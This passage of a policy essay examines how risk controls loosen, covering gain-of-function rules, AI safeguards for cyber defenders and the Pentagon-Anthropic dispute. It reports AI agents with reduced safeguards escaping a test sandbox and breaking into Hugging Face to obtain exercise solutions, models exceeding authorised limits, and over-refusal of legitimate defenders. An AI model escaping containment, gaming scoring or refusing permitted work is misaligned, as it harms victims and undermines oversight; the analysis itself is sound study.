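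The current U.S. policy, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), issued on 20 July, prohibits federal funding for research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, such as making an agent more harmful or more transmissible, if the result could seriously harm society. Work that merely might have such an outcome can go ahead after an independent panel confirms that it falls outside the ban. Institutions that break the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director calls the ban the first explicit prohibition.

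Emergencies can now speed up the review, though the formal standard stays the same. The panel should normally finish within 90 days, but an agency may ask for a decision within 30 if the potential benefits exceed the risks and the work is needed to respond to a declared health or agricultural emergency. An agency can also ask for the faster review because the research is "critical to national security". This second ground is more likely to become routine because it requires no declared emergency and has no end date.

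The new rules still allow for protective work. The U.S. Government says that the policy does not prohibit developing medical defences against biological weapons, and that reviewers should weigh this benefit against the possible harm. A lenient panel could therefore allow a lot of research in the name of defence. RAND's *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) recommends objective criteria for the banned category, which would at least make such leniency easier to detect.

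Privately funded research is the larger gap. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) explains that no overarching federal law governs laboratory safety, and that privately funded work mostly falls outside federal policy unless it involves listed pathogens. The 2026 policy only encourages institutions without federal funding to follow it. It also excludes purely computational research, including using software to design new agents, unless a foreign entity of concern takes part. The 2025 suspension remains in force until agencies have issued their guidance, due by mid-January 2027, and set up the new reviews.

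The American Society for Microbiology warns that the restrictions could hinder the response to outbreaks, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *New Policy Ends Federally Supported Gain-of-Function Research*. Wain-Hobson asks for one example of dangerous, rather than ordinary, gain-of-function research that helped to develop a test, a drug or a vaccine. His challenge is fair, but it leaves out preventive benefits such as earlier warning.

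### What biodefence has produced

Biodefence as a whole is much easier to justify. In the last three months of 2001, a national network of laboratories tested more than 120,000 samples for anthrax, and about 10,000 people at risk took antibiotics. The vaccine that health services used against mpox in 2022 exists largely because the US government had paid for a safer smallpox vaccine in case of an attack. Neither the anthrax response nor the vaccine depended on making a pathogen more dangerous. Air monitoring has been less successful. The Government Accountability Office found in 2015 that the Department of Homeland Security lacked reliable information on whether BioWatch, its network of samplers in American cities, could detect an attack.

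There is no way to know how many attacks vaccines and detectors have discouraged, and as Goldblat says, intentions cannot be verified. Auditors can, however, count the people and laboratories with access to each pathogen, and the accidents and losses they report. Health officials can also measure how long it takes to recognise an outbreak. In 2001, sixteen days passed between the postmark on the first letters and the announcement of the first case, and doctors at first mistook some of the skin infections for spider bites.

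Exaggeration can also be measured if officials record their warnings as probabilities with dates attached. A single warning that does not come true proves very little, but with several hundred, anyone could check whether agencies whose budgets depend on a threat consistently rate it higher than forecasters with nothing to gain, and which group is more accurate.

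## Cyber defenders and the safeguards on AI models

People who defend computer networks have to study attackers' code, just as vaccine researchers have to grow the organisms that an attacker would use. AI models are good at this work, but their safeguards often block it, because a question about how a piece of malware works looks the same whether a defender or an attacker sends it. In July 2026 the safeguards hindered a company that had just come under attack. That episode and the schemes that give defenders less restricted models both bear on premise 2, that demand produces exceptions, and premise 3, that exceptions outlast or outgrow the danger.

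### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for download. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how an intruder used a malicious dataset to exploit two weaknesses in the software that processes datasets and run code on a company machine. Over a weekend, the intruder collected passwords and access keys and moved into several groups of internal machines. The intruder reached some internal datasets, but the company found no sign of tampering with the models it offers to the public. The attack consisted of many thousands of separate actions by AI agents, which are programs that use an AI model to plan and carry out a task.

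Hugging Face did not know whose agents they were when it published this account on 16 July. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that they were its own. It had been measuring its models' hacking ability with ExploitGym, a set of exercises in breaking into software. The agents ran on a combination of models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype. OpenAI had reduced the models' refusals and left off the filters that normally block high-risk requests, because refusals would have prevented it from measuring how well the models could attack. The agents found an unknown flaw in a server inside the test environment and used it to reach the internet. They then inferred that Hugging Face might hold the solutions to the exercises, and broke in to get them. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, later judged that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the scoring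 worked.

The attack therefore began with an exception to the safeguards. OpenAI had a good reason for the exception and meant it to apply only during a test, but that depended on keeping the agents in a sealed environment, and they got out. Any scheme that gives trusted people a model with fewer refusals carries the same risk, because an honest user can still lose control of the model.

To find out what the agents had done, Hugging Face's staff had to go through a log of more than 17,000 events. They first sent material from the log to leading models through commercial services, which they did not name. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the material was full of real attack commands. The staff then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on their own machines, so neither the attack data nor the stolen keys left the company. With AI, the analysis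 took hours instead of the usual days.

In *The safety penalty*, a post for Cisco's threat research group Talos, Bianco (2026) says that switching to GLM-5.2 delayed Hugging Face's response. Hugging Face gives no figure for the delay, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the refusals delayed it by twenty minutes or a day. Bianco's stronger point is that Hugging Face, whose business includes hosting open-weight models, could switch at short notice, whereas most organisations would not know how.

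Hugging Face received no exception while it was investigating the attack. It lawfully avoided the control by using a model the control did not cover, much as five governments avoided the landmine ban by leaving the treaty. On 21 July, OpenAI, whose agents had caused the damage, announced that it had added Hugging Face to its trusted access scheme. Demand produced this exception, as premise 2 predicts, but it came after the worst was over.

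### How often models refuse defenders

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measured refusals in 2,390 exchanges from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional hackers. Every request therefore came from someone with permission and a defensive purpose. The researchers tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, all from 2024. A program searched the answers for phrases typical of a refusal. It counted flat refusals and answers that sent the student to a professional or gave only generic advice.

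| Requests | Share refused |
|---|---|
| All | 12.2% |
| With words such as "exploit" or "payload" | 30.5% |
| Without such words | 11.2% |
| Stating that the user was authorised | 21.8% |
| Not stating it | 11.6% |
| About making a system harder to attack | 43.8% |
| About analysing malware | 34.3% |
| About responding to an incident | 18.9% |
| About analysing logs | 0% |

Models refused students more often if they wrote that they were on the defending team or that the competition was an official one. Students may have mentioned this mainly when asking for something risky, which would produce the same pattern. To check, Campbell and colleagues reworded refused requests to leave out the statement, and the refusal rate for the same tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. If they reworded only the refused requests, some of that fall may come from asking a second time. The statement itself probably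 still causes some refusals. Attackers often pose as security researchers, and Campbell and colleagues suggest that models have learned to treat the claim as a trick.

Requests that combined a suspicious word with a claim of authorisation had the highest refusal rate in the study, 50%. The published rates imply that there were only about ten such requests, so this figure deserves little weight.

A model cannot verify a user's claim to be a cyber defender, so it would be reasonable for the model to disregard it. When the claim counts against the user, honest defenders do worse by explaining themselves. The obvious remedy is a trusted access scheme, in which the developer checks who users are before the conversation starts.

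The study doesn't show how many attackers the same safeguards stopped, so it can't establish whether stopping them justifies refusing 12% of defenders. It also tested old models, none of which refused a request about logs, whereas Hugging Face was trying to analyse logs when it met the refusals in 2026. Its logs contained live attack code, and newer services may screen requests more strictly. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* reported in August 2026 that many defenders were still meeting high refusal rates across the leading models.

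### What Hugging Face's chief executive asked for

In its disclosure, Hugging Face concluded from the refusals that defenders should have a capable model tested and ready on their own machines before an attack. It wrote that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, went further in an interview for *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026). He called the leading American companies' closed models dangerous to rely on during an attack, because they may refuse to examine malicious code or may flag the user's account. He said open models let his staff work "without asking anyone's permission". His business is built on open models, and even before the attack he had spoken out against restricting them.

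After OpenAI admitted responsibility, Delangue met its executives. According to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*, he said on 25 July that he had asked them to release the details of the hack for others to study and to provide $100 million of computing power for cyber defences. The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* adds that he wanted to build these defences with both open and closed models. A day later the chip maker Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, with Hugging Face as a founding member. The alliance argues that defenders need open models they can run themselves.

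The company asked for information and computing power, and none of its requests would loosen the safeguards on a public model. Few companies have had a better self-defence justification for seeking looser safeguards, but this one did not need them because it already had a model that did what the company wanted.

Others used the episode to argue for looser safeguards. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's adviser on AI, wrote that there was "no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without issue". The episode only partly supports this justification, which rests on rivalry with China. An American company's safeguards slowed an American victim, but the attack came from American models running without safeguards.

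### Which schemes came before the break-in

The order of events suggests that the wider access defenders gained in August 2026 was not a reaction to the attack in July.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| December 2025 | OpenAI says it is preparing a trusted access scheme for cyber defence |
| April 2026 | Anthropic announces Claude Mythos and shares it only with partners in Project Glasswing |
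| May or June 2026 | OpenAI launches Daybreak, its programme of security tools and models for defenders |
| June 2026 | OpenAI makes its cyber model more permissive and lets security vendors use a trusted-access model for their customers |
| Mid-July 2026 | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face |
| 10 August 2026 | OpenAI divides Daybreak into two tiers, Blue and Red, and releases GPT-5.6-Cyber |
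| 3 September 2026 | OpenAI commits $1 billion to subsidised access and support for defenders |
| 5 November 2026 | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Cyber to selected Red customers |

OpenAI's first reason for a trusted access scheme was the hacking ability of its own models. Its *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reported that scores on a type of hacking exercise had risen from 27% to 76% in three months. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats* mentions the planned scheme, which OpenAI later named Trusted Access for Cyber, in its account of that announcement. An action plan that OpenAI published before the break-in lists "Democratizing cyber defense" as the first of five aims.

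Anthropic's scheme was narrower. The company considered Claude Mythos too dangerous for public release and gave it only to partners in Project Glasswing. OpenAI followed with Daybreak. According to The Verge Today, which appears to repost articles from The Verge, Daybreak launched just over a month after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, which would mean May. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* dates the launch to June. In either case, Daybreak was running before the attack.

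Access to OpenAI's cyber models had also widened earlier in one important way. Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* reports that approved organisations had mainly used the models on systems they owned or had permission to test. A new partner programme let security vendors build GPT-5.5, with the reduced safeguards that trusted access allows, into the products and services they sell.

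It is less clear whether the break-in led to the August release. By the time OpenAI announced GPT-5.6-Cyber, its researchers had used the finished model to find a serious flaw in the Chrome browser, and Google had fixed it. OpenAI must therefore have finished training some time before 10 August, and probably planned the model before the break-in. The company said it reduced refusals because security researchers had reported repeatedly running into them. The break-in may have brought the launch forward or made it easier to defend, but the only loosening that clearly resulted from it is Hugging Face's admission to the scheme.

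### What OpenAI's August figures measure

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often four versions of the company's models completed requests about advanced hacking techniques, such as getting past a login check or combining several flaws into one attack. The public version of GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them, and the same model with Daybreak Blue completed 2.0%. GPT-5.5-Cyber, the earlier specialised model, completed 57.3%, and GPT-5.6-Cyber, which is available only through Daybreak Red, completed 95.0%.

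The gap between 2% and 95% arises because the safeguards are layered. The Blue tier removes the filters around GPT-5.6 Sol but leaves in place the training OpenAI gave the model to refuse. For the Red tier, OpenAI trained a separate model to refuse less.

One of the sample requests is for a program that bypasses the password store on an Apple computer and decrypts the Chrome browser's cookies, the small files that keep a user logged in to websites. Only GPT-5.6-Cyber answered it. A company might hire a tester to show how much a thief could take this way, and the tester and the thief would need the same program.

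The test is weak evidence about ordinary defensive work. OpenAI chose its requests from the more offensive kinds of security work, although TechRadar describes them as requests that defenders usually make. OpenAI recommends Blue for malware analysis and incident response, the work Hugging Face was doing, but has published no completion rate for those tasks. So the 2% figure does not show that Blue would have failed Hugging Face. The test is also OpenAI's own, and TechRadar could not verify the results.

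By November OpenAI had a more capable cyber model, but the pattern was the same. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% of the tasks in a test of attacks on remote systems, while GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's general model, refused all of them even with Daybreak Blue. The August result was also 95%, but it came from a different test, so the two are not comparable. OpenAI rates GPT-6 Cyber "Critical" for hacking ability, a level above GPT-5.6-Cyber.

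The newest models have in some respects become harder to access. OpenAI's Daybreak help page says that Blue reduces refusals on GPT-5.6 Sol and a few other models, but that GPT-6.2 Astra keeps its standard safeguards unless an organisation has Red. Individuals cannot apply for Red. An organisation with Red still needs separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber, and reduced refusals stay off until someone turns them on. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* reports that some researchers complain that the limits on Blue disadvantage them against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed.

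### Limits that tightened in the same months

In June 2026 the Trump administration used export controls to stop Anthropic from distributing two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Forlini, it acted after reports that someone had bypassed Fable's safeguards on hacking. The administration also asked OpenAI to restrict the release of GPT-5.6 Sol until the company could show that its safeguards were strong enough.

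Unlike trusted access, export controls can sort people by nationality. American export rules can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreign national as an export, even inside the United States. Nationality is easier to check than intent, but it is a poor guide to it. Such a rule can shut out a hospital's security team in Lyon along with the criminals attacking the hospital, while still allowing access to an American criminal. The block on Anthropic's models does not seem to have lasted in its original form, since Bianco described Fable as already on the market in late August.

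OpenAI also restricted its own releases. In early August it announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in GPT-6 Astra, and it delayed the model's release. Three days after the announcement, it released GPT-5.6-Cyber to vetted defenders. When Astra came out in September, Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI was not making all of its security functions equally accessible. Bianco sees a general pattern in which models come with tighter safeguards as they get better at hacking.

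Vetted users also face new conditions. OpenAI checks their identity, monitors what they do and requires them to attest that their work is lawful. Since September, individual members of Daybreak have had to log in with a physical security key, so a stolen password alone no longer gives access. Customers using GPT-6 Cyber must send requests from network addresses they have registered.

The same danger therefore led to looser limits for a vetted group and tighter limits for everyone else, much as fear of another attack did in American biodefence after 2001.

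### The case for giving defenders wide access

Two weeks before the break-in, *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (Saxe, 2026) argued that limits on closed models mostly hurt defenders. Attackers can already remove the safeguards from open-weight models that are only a few months behind, so they have little reason to rely on a closed model whose developer watches for abuse and can cut them off. Defenders outnumber attackers, have more computing power, and control the software under attack, so they can check it before anyone else sees it. Saxe would therefore make advanced hacking ability widely available in closed models, with monitoring and a rapid response to misuse.

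His argument does not depend on an emergency. He writes that "the sky is not falling" and that AI has so far mostly helped attackers do familiar things faster. A change made for his reasons could count as justified adaptation, because those reasons would hold even in a quiet year. Events in July made his reassurance look less secure. Hugging Face was broken into, and Forlini reports that the security company Sysdig documented what it called the first ransomware attack carried out entirely by an AI agent. But if attackers are getting better, his case for equipping defenders becomes more urgent.

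Saxe also wants American companies to publish stronger open-weight models, partly because he fears that much of the democratic world will otherwise run on models under indirect Chinese control. He is using rivalry with China to justify a step that nobody can reverse, whereas a company can withdraw a monitored service for defenders.

Bianco wants each security team to have the final say over what its AI will do. He uses the term "safety penalty" for the time defenders lose when a model refuses legitimate work. A team should record how often its models refuse and keep a less restricted one in reserve. The reserve model would help a hospital under attack without any change to public safeguards. But a reserve model that never refuses is also available to a dishonest employee, and to an intruder who has got into the hospital's network.

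OpenAI's own argument depends much more on urgency. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) describes a "defender's window", a narrowing opportunity to close security gaps before attackers exploit them with AI. OpenAI wants defenders to use the $1 billion commitment within six months. It will go first to organisations such as water utilities, local governments and small banks. These organisations run old systems and cannot afford large security teams, so a capable model would probably help them most.

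The window is an awkward reason for an exception because nobody can say when it will have closed. After it closes, attackers will have powerful tools and defenders will need theirs even more. The argument therefore supports widening access while the window is open, but not withdrawing it afterwards. OpenAI also sells access to these models, so it benefits if customers believe that time is short. This doesn't make its warning false, and its agents did break into a well-run company over a weekend.

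### The case for keeping access narrow

Anthropic limited Claude Mythos to a small group because it considered a model this capable too dangerous in the wrong hands. The Verge Today reports that at least a few unauthorised parties got access anyway. This evidence is thin, with no details of who they were or what they did.

Both sides can use a leak like that. Advocates of wide access can argue that narrow schemes keep out defenders but not attackers. Their opponents can point out that a larger scheme has more places to leak from. Suppose each approved organisation has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of letting an outsider in, a figure invented for illustration. With 50 organisations, the chance of at least one leak is about 5% a year. With 2,000, the number of organisations and workspaces that OpenAI said were using Daybreak in September, it is about 86%. A leak from a hosted service is less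 serious than stolen weights, because the developer can close the account once it notices. But vetting still has to become much more reliable as a scheme grows to keep the total risk the same.

Vetting also cannot prevent a model from exceeding its instructions. OpenAI warns that models with reduced safeguards carry risks from misalignment as well as misuse. According to ETV Bharat, GPT-5.6-Cyber stayed within its authorised limits in 94.49% of OpenAI's tests and exceeded them in about one in eighteen. GPT-6 Cyber stayed within its limits in 99.93%, a rate of seven violations per 10,000 tests. If those results carry over to real work, the newer model is much safer to provide, but approved customers had already had access to the older one for three months.

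The best evidence that these models help defenders comes from a small number of experts. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Cyber found 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser, and that its maker, Mozilla, began fixing them soon after. The model also produced working attacks for 948 flaws in Linux, the operating system that runs most of the world's servers. One capable team can find a flaw in Firefox for everyone who uses it, which favours narrow access for finding flaws in widely used software. But narrow access does little for a water utility whose control system exists nowhere else.

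Much of the disagreement depends on how long the best closed models stay ahead of open-weight ones. If open-weight models catch up within a few months, as Saxe says, keeping a new closed model from the public gives defenders those months to find and fix flaws. After that, the restriction protects very little. A sensible scheme would therefore limit the newest model to a few users and relax the limits on older ones, as OpenAI's tiers roughly do. The risk is that small relaxations add up, as Bengio and colleagues describe for open-weight releases.

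### Erosion or sorting by user

The four measures give a mixed picture of OpenAI's models. The middle column describes them before trusted access began.

| Measure | Late 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may use a less restricted model | A scheme for vetted users was in preparation | Approved individuals through Blue, and approved organisations through Blue or Red |
| For what | Cyber defence, according to the plan | Incident response and malware analysis; through Red, also writing attack code and testing systems with permission |
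| For how long | No end date announced | No end date for the scheme, though OpenAI retires individual models |
| Can it be undone? | Nothing yet to undo | Accounts, yes; attack code and flaws that users have already obtained, no |

So far, OpenAI seems to be sorting access by user more than eroding its safeguards. The public version of GPT-5.6 Sol still refused nearly every request in OpenAI's August test, and the newest general models keep their standard safeguards even for Blue members. OpenAI made the control depend on who is asking, whereas the countries that left the landmine treaty lifted the ban for their whole armies. The change also resembles the remedy Rostad proposed for hospital records. If incident responders need a less restricted model every working day, it is more honest to give them standing permission than to have them constantly use an emergency override.

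Uses have spread, however. The partner programme of June 2026 extended reduced safeguards from systems that approved organisations looked after themselves to products for their customers. This is still defence, since a customer who hires a security company presumably wants its help, but the people who benefit no longer have to pass OpenAI's vetting. Daybreak's users also include law enforcement organisations, which OpenAI's terms confine to defensive work on systems they own or have permission to test. Nobody has reported a police force using Daybreak Red to break into suspects' phones, but that would erode controls in the same way as the border police clearing tunnels with chlorine shells.

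The scheme does not yet qualify as justified adaptation either. Saxe's reasons for it would still apply after any particular danger had passed, but OpenAI decides who gets access, sells that access, and designs the tests it uses to judge the models. Outsiders can examine the figures it publishes, but these omit how many applicants it turns away, how many approved users it has removed, and how often Blue refuses an incident responder.

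The strongest evidence for premise 2 is the rise from 57.3% to 95.0%. Security researchers complained about refusals, and OpenAI trained a model that refused them less. Demand therefore produced an exception, although it came from professionals over months, not from a frightened public after an attack. Premise 3 is harder to judge because the scheme is about a year old and has no end date to check it against. OpenAI could help test it by repeating its August test on every new public model. If the 1.5% figure rose after each major attack and stayed up, the loosening would have spread from vetted defenders to everyone.

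## Military need and foreign rivals as reasons to relax AI limits

In the winter of 2025–26, a US defence official asked Anthropic whether its limits on military use would stop its AI model, Claude, from helping to shoot down a missile heading for the United States. In the dispute that followed over who sets such limits, the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for anything lawful without asking Anthropic first. In OpenAI's trusted access scheme for cyber defenders, by contrast, the company decides who gets a less restricted model.

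### Two accounts of one conversation

Anthropic forbade the military to use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a conversation in early December between Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Michael asked whether Anthropic would refuse to help if hypersonic missiles were approaching American soil and Claude could stop them. People familiar with the administration say Amodei answered that the Pentagon should check with Anthropic during the attack.

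In the version reported in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic*, the scenario involves an intercontinental ballistic missile and the meeting takes place in January. A defence official paraphrased Amodei as offering to take a call and work something out. Michael may have raised the scenario twice, or the story may have changed in the retelling.

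Anthropic called the claim about Amodei's answer "patently false". Its spokesman told Albergotti that every draft contract it proposed would have let its models support missile defence and similar uses, and people familiar with its view said it had offered an explicit exception. Both sides could be partly right, since Anthropic may have offered the exception in writing while Amodei answered the question badly. The written offer matters more because soldiers would have worked under the contract.

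### What the missile scenario can settle

If only Claude can stop a real missile, then using Claude passes the test of necessity, and hardly anyone would want a limit to prevent it. A ban on autonomous weapons that made no allowance for missile defence would therefore be badly drafted. An exception for missile defence would fix that without also permitting the use of Claude for domestic surveillance, which isn't needed to shoot down a missile.

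The Pentagon was asking for "all lawful uses", and most of those are harder to judge than missile defence. A missile has nobody on board, its path shows where it is going, and it could destroy a city if it lands. None of this applies to a drone choosing which of several men on a road to kill. The scenario also assumes that Claude works, but Amodei's main objection to autonomous weapons was that current AI is not reliable enough for them. Even simpler automation has failed at air defence. In 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft over Iraq, killing three airmen.

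The countdown is misleading too, because engineers would have to build and test the connection between an AI model and an interceptor months before any launch. That leaves time to agree on terms.

The Pentagon had a better argument than the missile example. "You can't lead tactical ops by exception," an official told Albergotti. Situations arise in war that nobody listed in a contract, and a commander who has to wonder whether a supplier will approve may decide not to rely on its product. If Amodei did suggest a phone call, his answer illustrates the problem. This is a good reason to have a fast way of granting exceptions, run by someone inside the government, but a weaker reason to remove the limits altogether, including in peacetime.

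"Lawful" is also a limit that the government itself interprets and can change. Amodei argued that existing surveillance law does not account for what AI can do with data that is already public. Michael replied that an elected government, not a technology company, should have the final say. Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, said it had no interest in mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. If so, Anthropic's limits would hardly have constrained the Pentagon, though an official could still object to giving a supplier a veto over things the government has no plans to do. Albergotti cites a third view, from the legal publication *Lawfare*, that Congress should set these rules.

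### The February deadline and the terms other companies accepted

On 24 February 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic until 5:01 pm that Friday to accept "all lawful uses". Officials threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to compel the company to supply Claude without restrictions. Nolan (2026), in *The Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO a ‘liar’ with a ‘God complex’*, points out that this would have used emergency powers to settle a contract dispute in peacetime. Officials also threatened to label Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", which would bar military contractors from using its products in their defence work. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, called the threats contradictory because they treated Claude as essential to national security and Anthropic as a danger to it.

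Anthropic refused, but The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that its rivals OpenAI, Google and xAI had already accepted use for all lawful purposes in unclassified work, and that xAI had also signed a deal for classified systems. More than 330 employees of Google DeepMind and OpenAI signed a letter supporting Anthropic, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told his employees that he would seek the same two limits as Anthropic.

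OpenAI announced a deal for classified work within about a day of the deadline. It agreed to let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes, but the contract bars using them to direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. This limit covers much the same subject as Anthropic's, but the Pentagon can loosen it by rewriting its own policy. Google reportedly signed a classified deal on similar terms in April.

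### The blacklisting and the court rulings

President Trump ordered federal agencies to phase out Anthropic's products, and in March the Pentagon formally designated the company a supply-chain risk. According to Nolan, the government normally reserves this treatment for companies, such as Huawei, from adversary countries. The Pentagon relied on two laws, and the courts have so far disagreed about them.

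In August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, ruled against the designation under the first law. PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), an opinion piece, explains that this law focuses on adversaries who might sabotage government systems. Lin found no articulable basis for believing Anthropic would do so. She concluded that officials wanted to make a public example of the company for criticising the government, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

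The second law covers "any person" who could disrupt or manipulate the technology, whatever the motive. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under this law by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as saying it had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's noble intentions. But the majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would design Claude to refuse tasks the military considered necessary. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a contractor who openly enforces restrictions is not the kind of risk the law addresses.

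The ruling matters beyond Anthropic because, while it stands, a developer's openly announced safeguard can count as a reason to blacklist the developer. Urgency also weakened a check on the government. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) describes an immediate blacklisting on urgent national security grounds. Anthropic complains that the Pentagon skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

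Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. Its supporters include Leon Panetta, a former CIA director (Foretek (2026), in *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). The administration opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later Morse predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings in favour of the executive.

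This is mixed evidence for premise 2, that demand produces exceptions. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports that the Pentagon, the most powerful customer in the country, demanded an exception and Anthropic refused, losing business that the company puts at billions of dollars. But the Pentagon could go to other suppliers, just as Hugging Face could turn to a Chinese model. Anthropic's limits remain in its terms of use, but they have much less effect on what the military does with AI.

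### The Pentagon's exemption from its own ban

The ban on Claude is itself a control, and the Pentagon soon allowed exceptions to it, even though officials had called the product a security risk. CBS News reported in March that an internal memo gave the armed forces 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. The memo allowed exemptions for mission-critical work that directly supported national security operations and had no viable alternative.

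That isn't necessarily hypocritical, since a supplier can be unreliable and still be hard to replace at short notice. The terms were also fairly strict. A unit had to show that it had no alternative, which resembles the test of necessity, and submit a plan for reducing the risk. Anthropic had reportedly offered the Pentagon a similar arrangement, a general limit with a stated exception for a critical mission. The Pentagon rejected that offer but used the same approach in its own rule.

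### The waiver in Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, also has an emergency exception. The directive, first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, allows such weapons but requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review the design, the testing and the legal questions before the military develops an autonomous weapon, and again before it fields one.

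Pentagon policy exempts some systems from this review, including human-supervised weapons that protect a base or ship against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle one by one. This exemption therefore already covered much of what the missile question was about.

For other weapons, only the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review, in cases of "urgent military need". But the directive does not define urgent need or require a waiver to end on a fixed date. The weapon could therefore remain in use after the need has passed without ever having had the senior review, although the law of war would still apply to it.

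The 2023 directive was in force at the end of February 2026, when OpenAI's contract cited it, and the Pentagon does not appear to have announced a replacement since. A defence secretary can rewrite it without a vote in Congress, though he must tell its defence committees. In January 2026 Hegseth told the military to adopt AI as though the country were at war. His memo set up a board that can waive requirements not set by statute, which would seem to include the directive's. A department that treats peacetime as war can claim urgent need at any time, although such claims are supposed to be occasional.

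### The rivalry justification, premise by premise

Officials and companies have also cited rivalry with China for years as a reason to regulate AI developers lightly. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice" and identifies three premises that must all be true for the argument to hold: a period of fast, unregulated development produces a lasting lead, safety rules slow developers enough to matter, and reaching the frontier first adds more security than the new dangers take away.

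Abiri cites a popular ranking as evidence that the American lead in AI will not last. The best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. Americans had far more money and computing power, but cheaper training, published research and researchers who changed jobs helped others catch up. But the gap has not closed since then. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts the Chinese lag at six to seven months and cites an average of about seven months from the research group Epoch AI.

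A short lead could still be decisive if AI systems soon do most of the work of building their successors. A country that reached that point seven months before its rivals might pull far ahead. Abiri accepts that giving up safety for speed might be rational if a year of superiority brought decisive benefits, but thinks rivals would soon have the same dangerous capabilities.

Some rules slow AI developers down much more than others. Reporting an incident takes a frontier developer very little effort, but a six-month ban on training would delay its work substantially. Abiri argues that clear rules can reduce uncertainty and attract investment, though much of the research he relies on concerns environmental regulation.

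The premise that a country becomes safer by building the most powerful AI first is the hardest to test. The break-in at Hugging Face supports Abiri's view, because the danger came from American models running without their usual safeguards. Amodei answers that an authoritarian state with the most powerful AI would be worse, and that carefully built models are among the best defences against careless ones. Both claims can be true, so the choice depends on how much danger each loosening of safeguards adds and how much it increases the lead over rivals. Nobody has good estimates of either.

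It is wrong to say that China has no AI rules, though there is a better case that it has no comparable safety rules. When China issued rules for generative AI in 2023, it dropped a plan for blanket licensing, which Abiri sees as evidence of the same competitive pressure in Beijing. But it kept security assessments and strict controls on content. Those controls protect the Communist Party more than they protect people from dangerous models.

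### Competitor clauses in developers' safety policies

Some developers' own rules allow them to relax safeguards in response to a rival. OpenAI added such a clause to its Preparedness Framework, its policy on catastrophic risks, in April 2025. If another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements. It must first confirm that the risks have really changed and that relaxing the requirements would not meaningfully add to them. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

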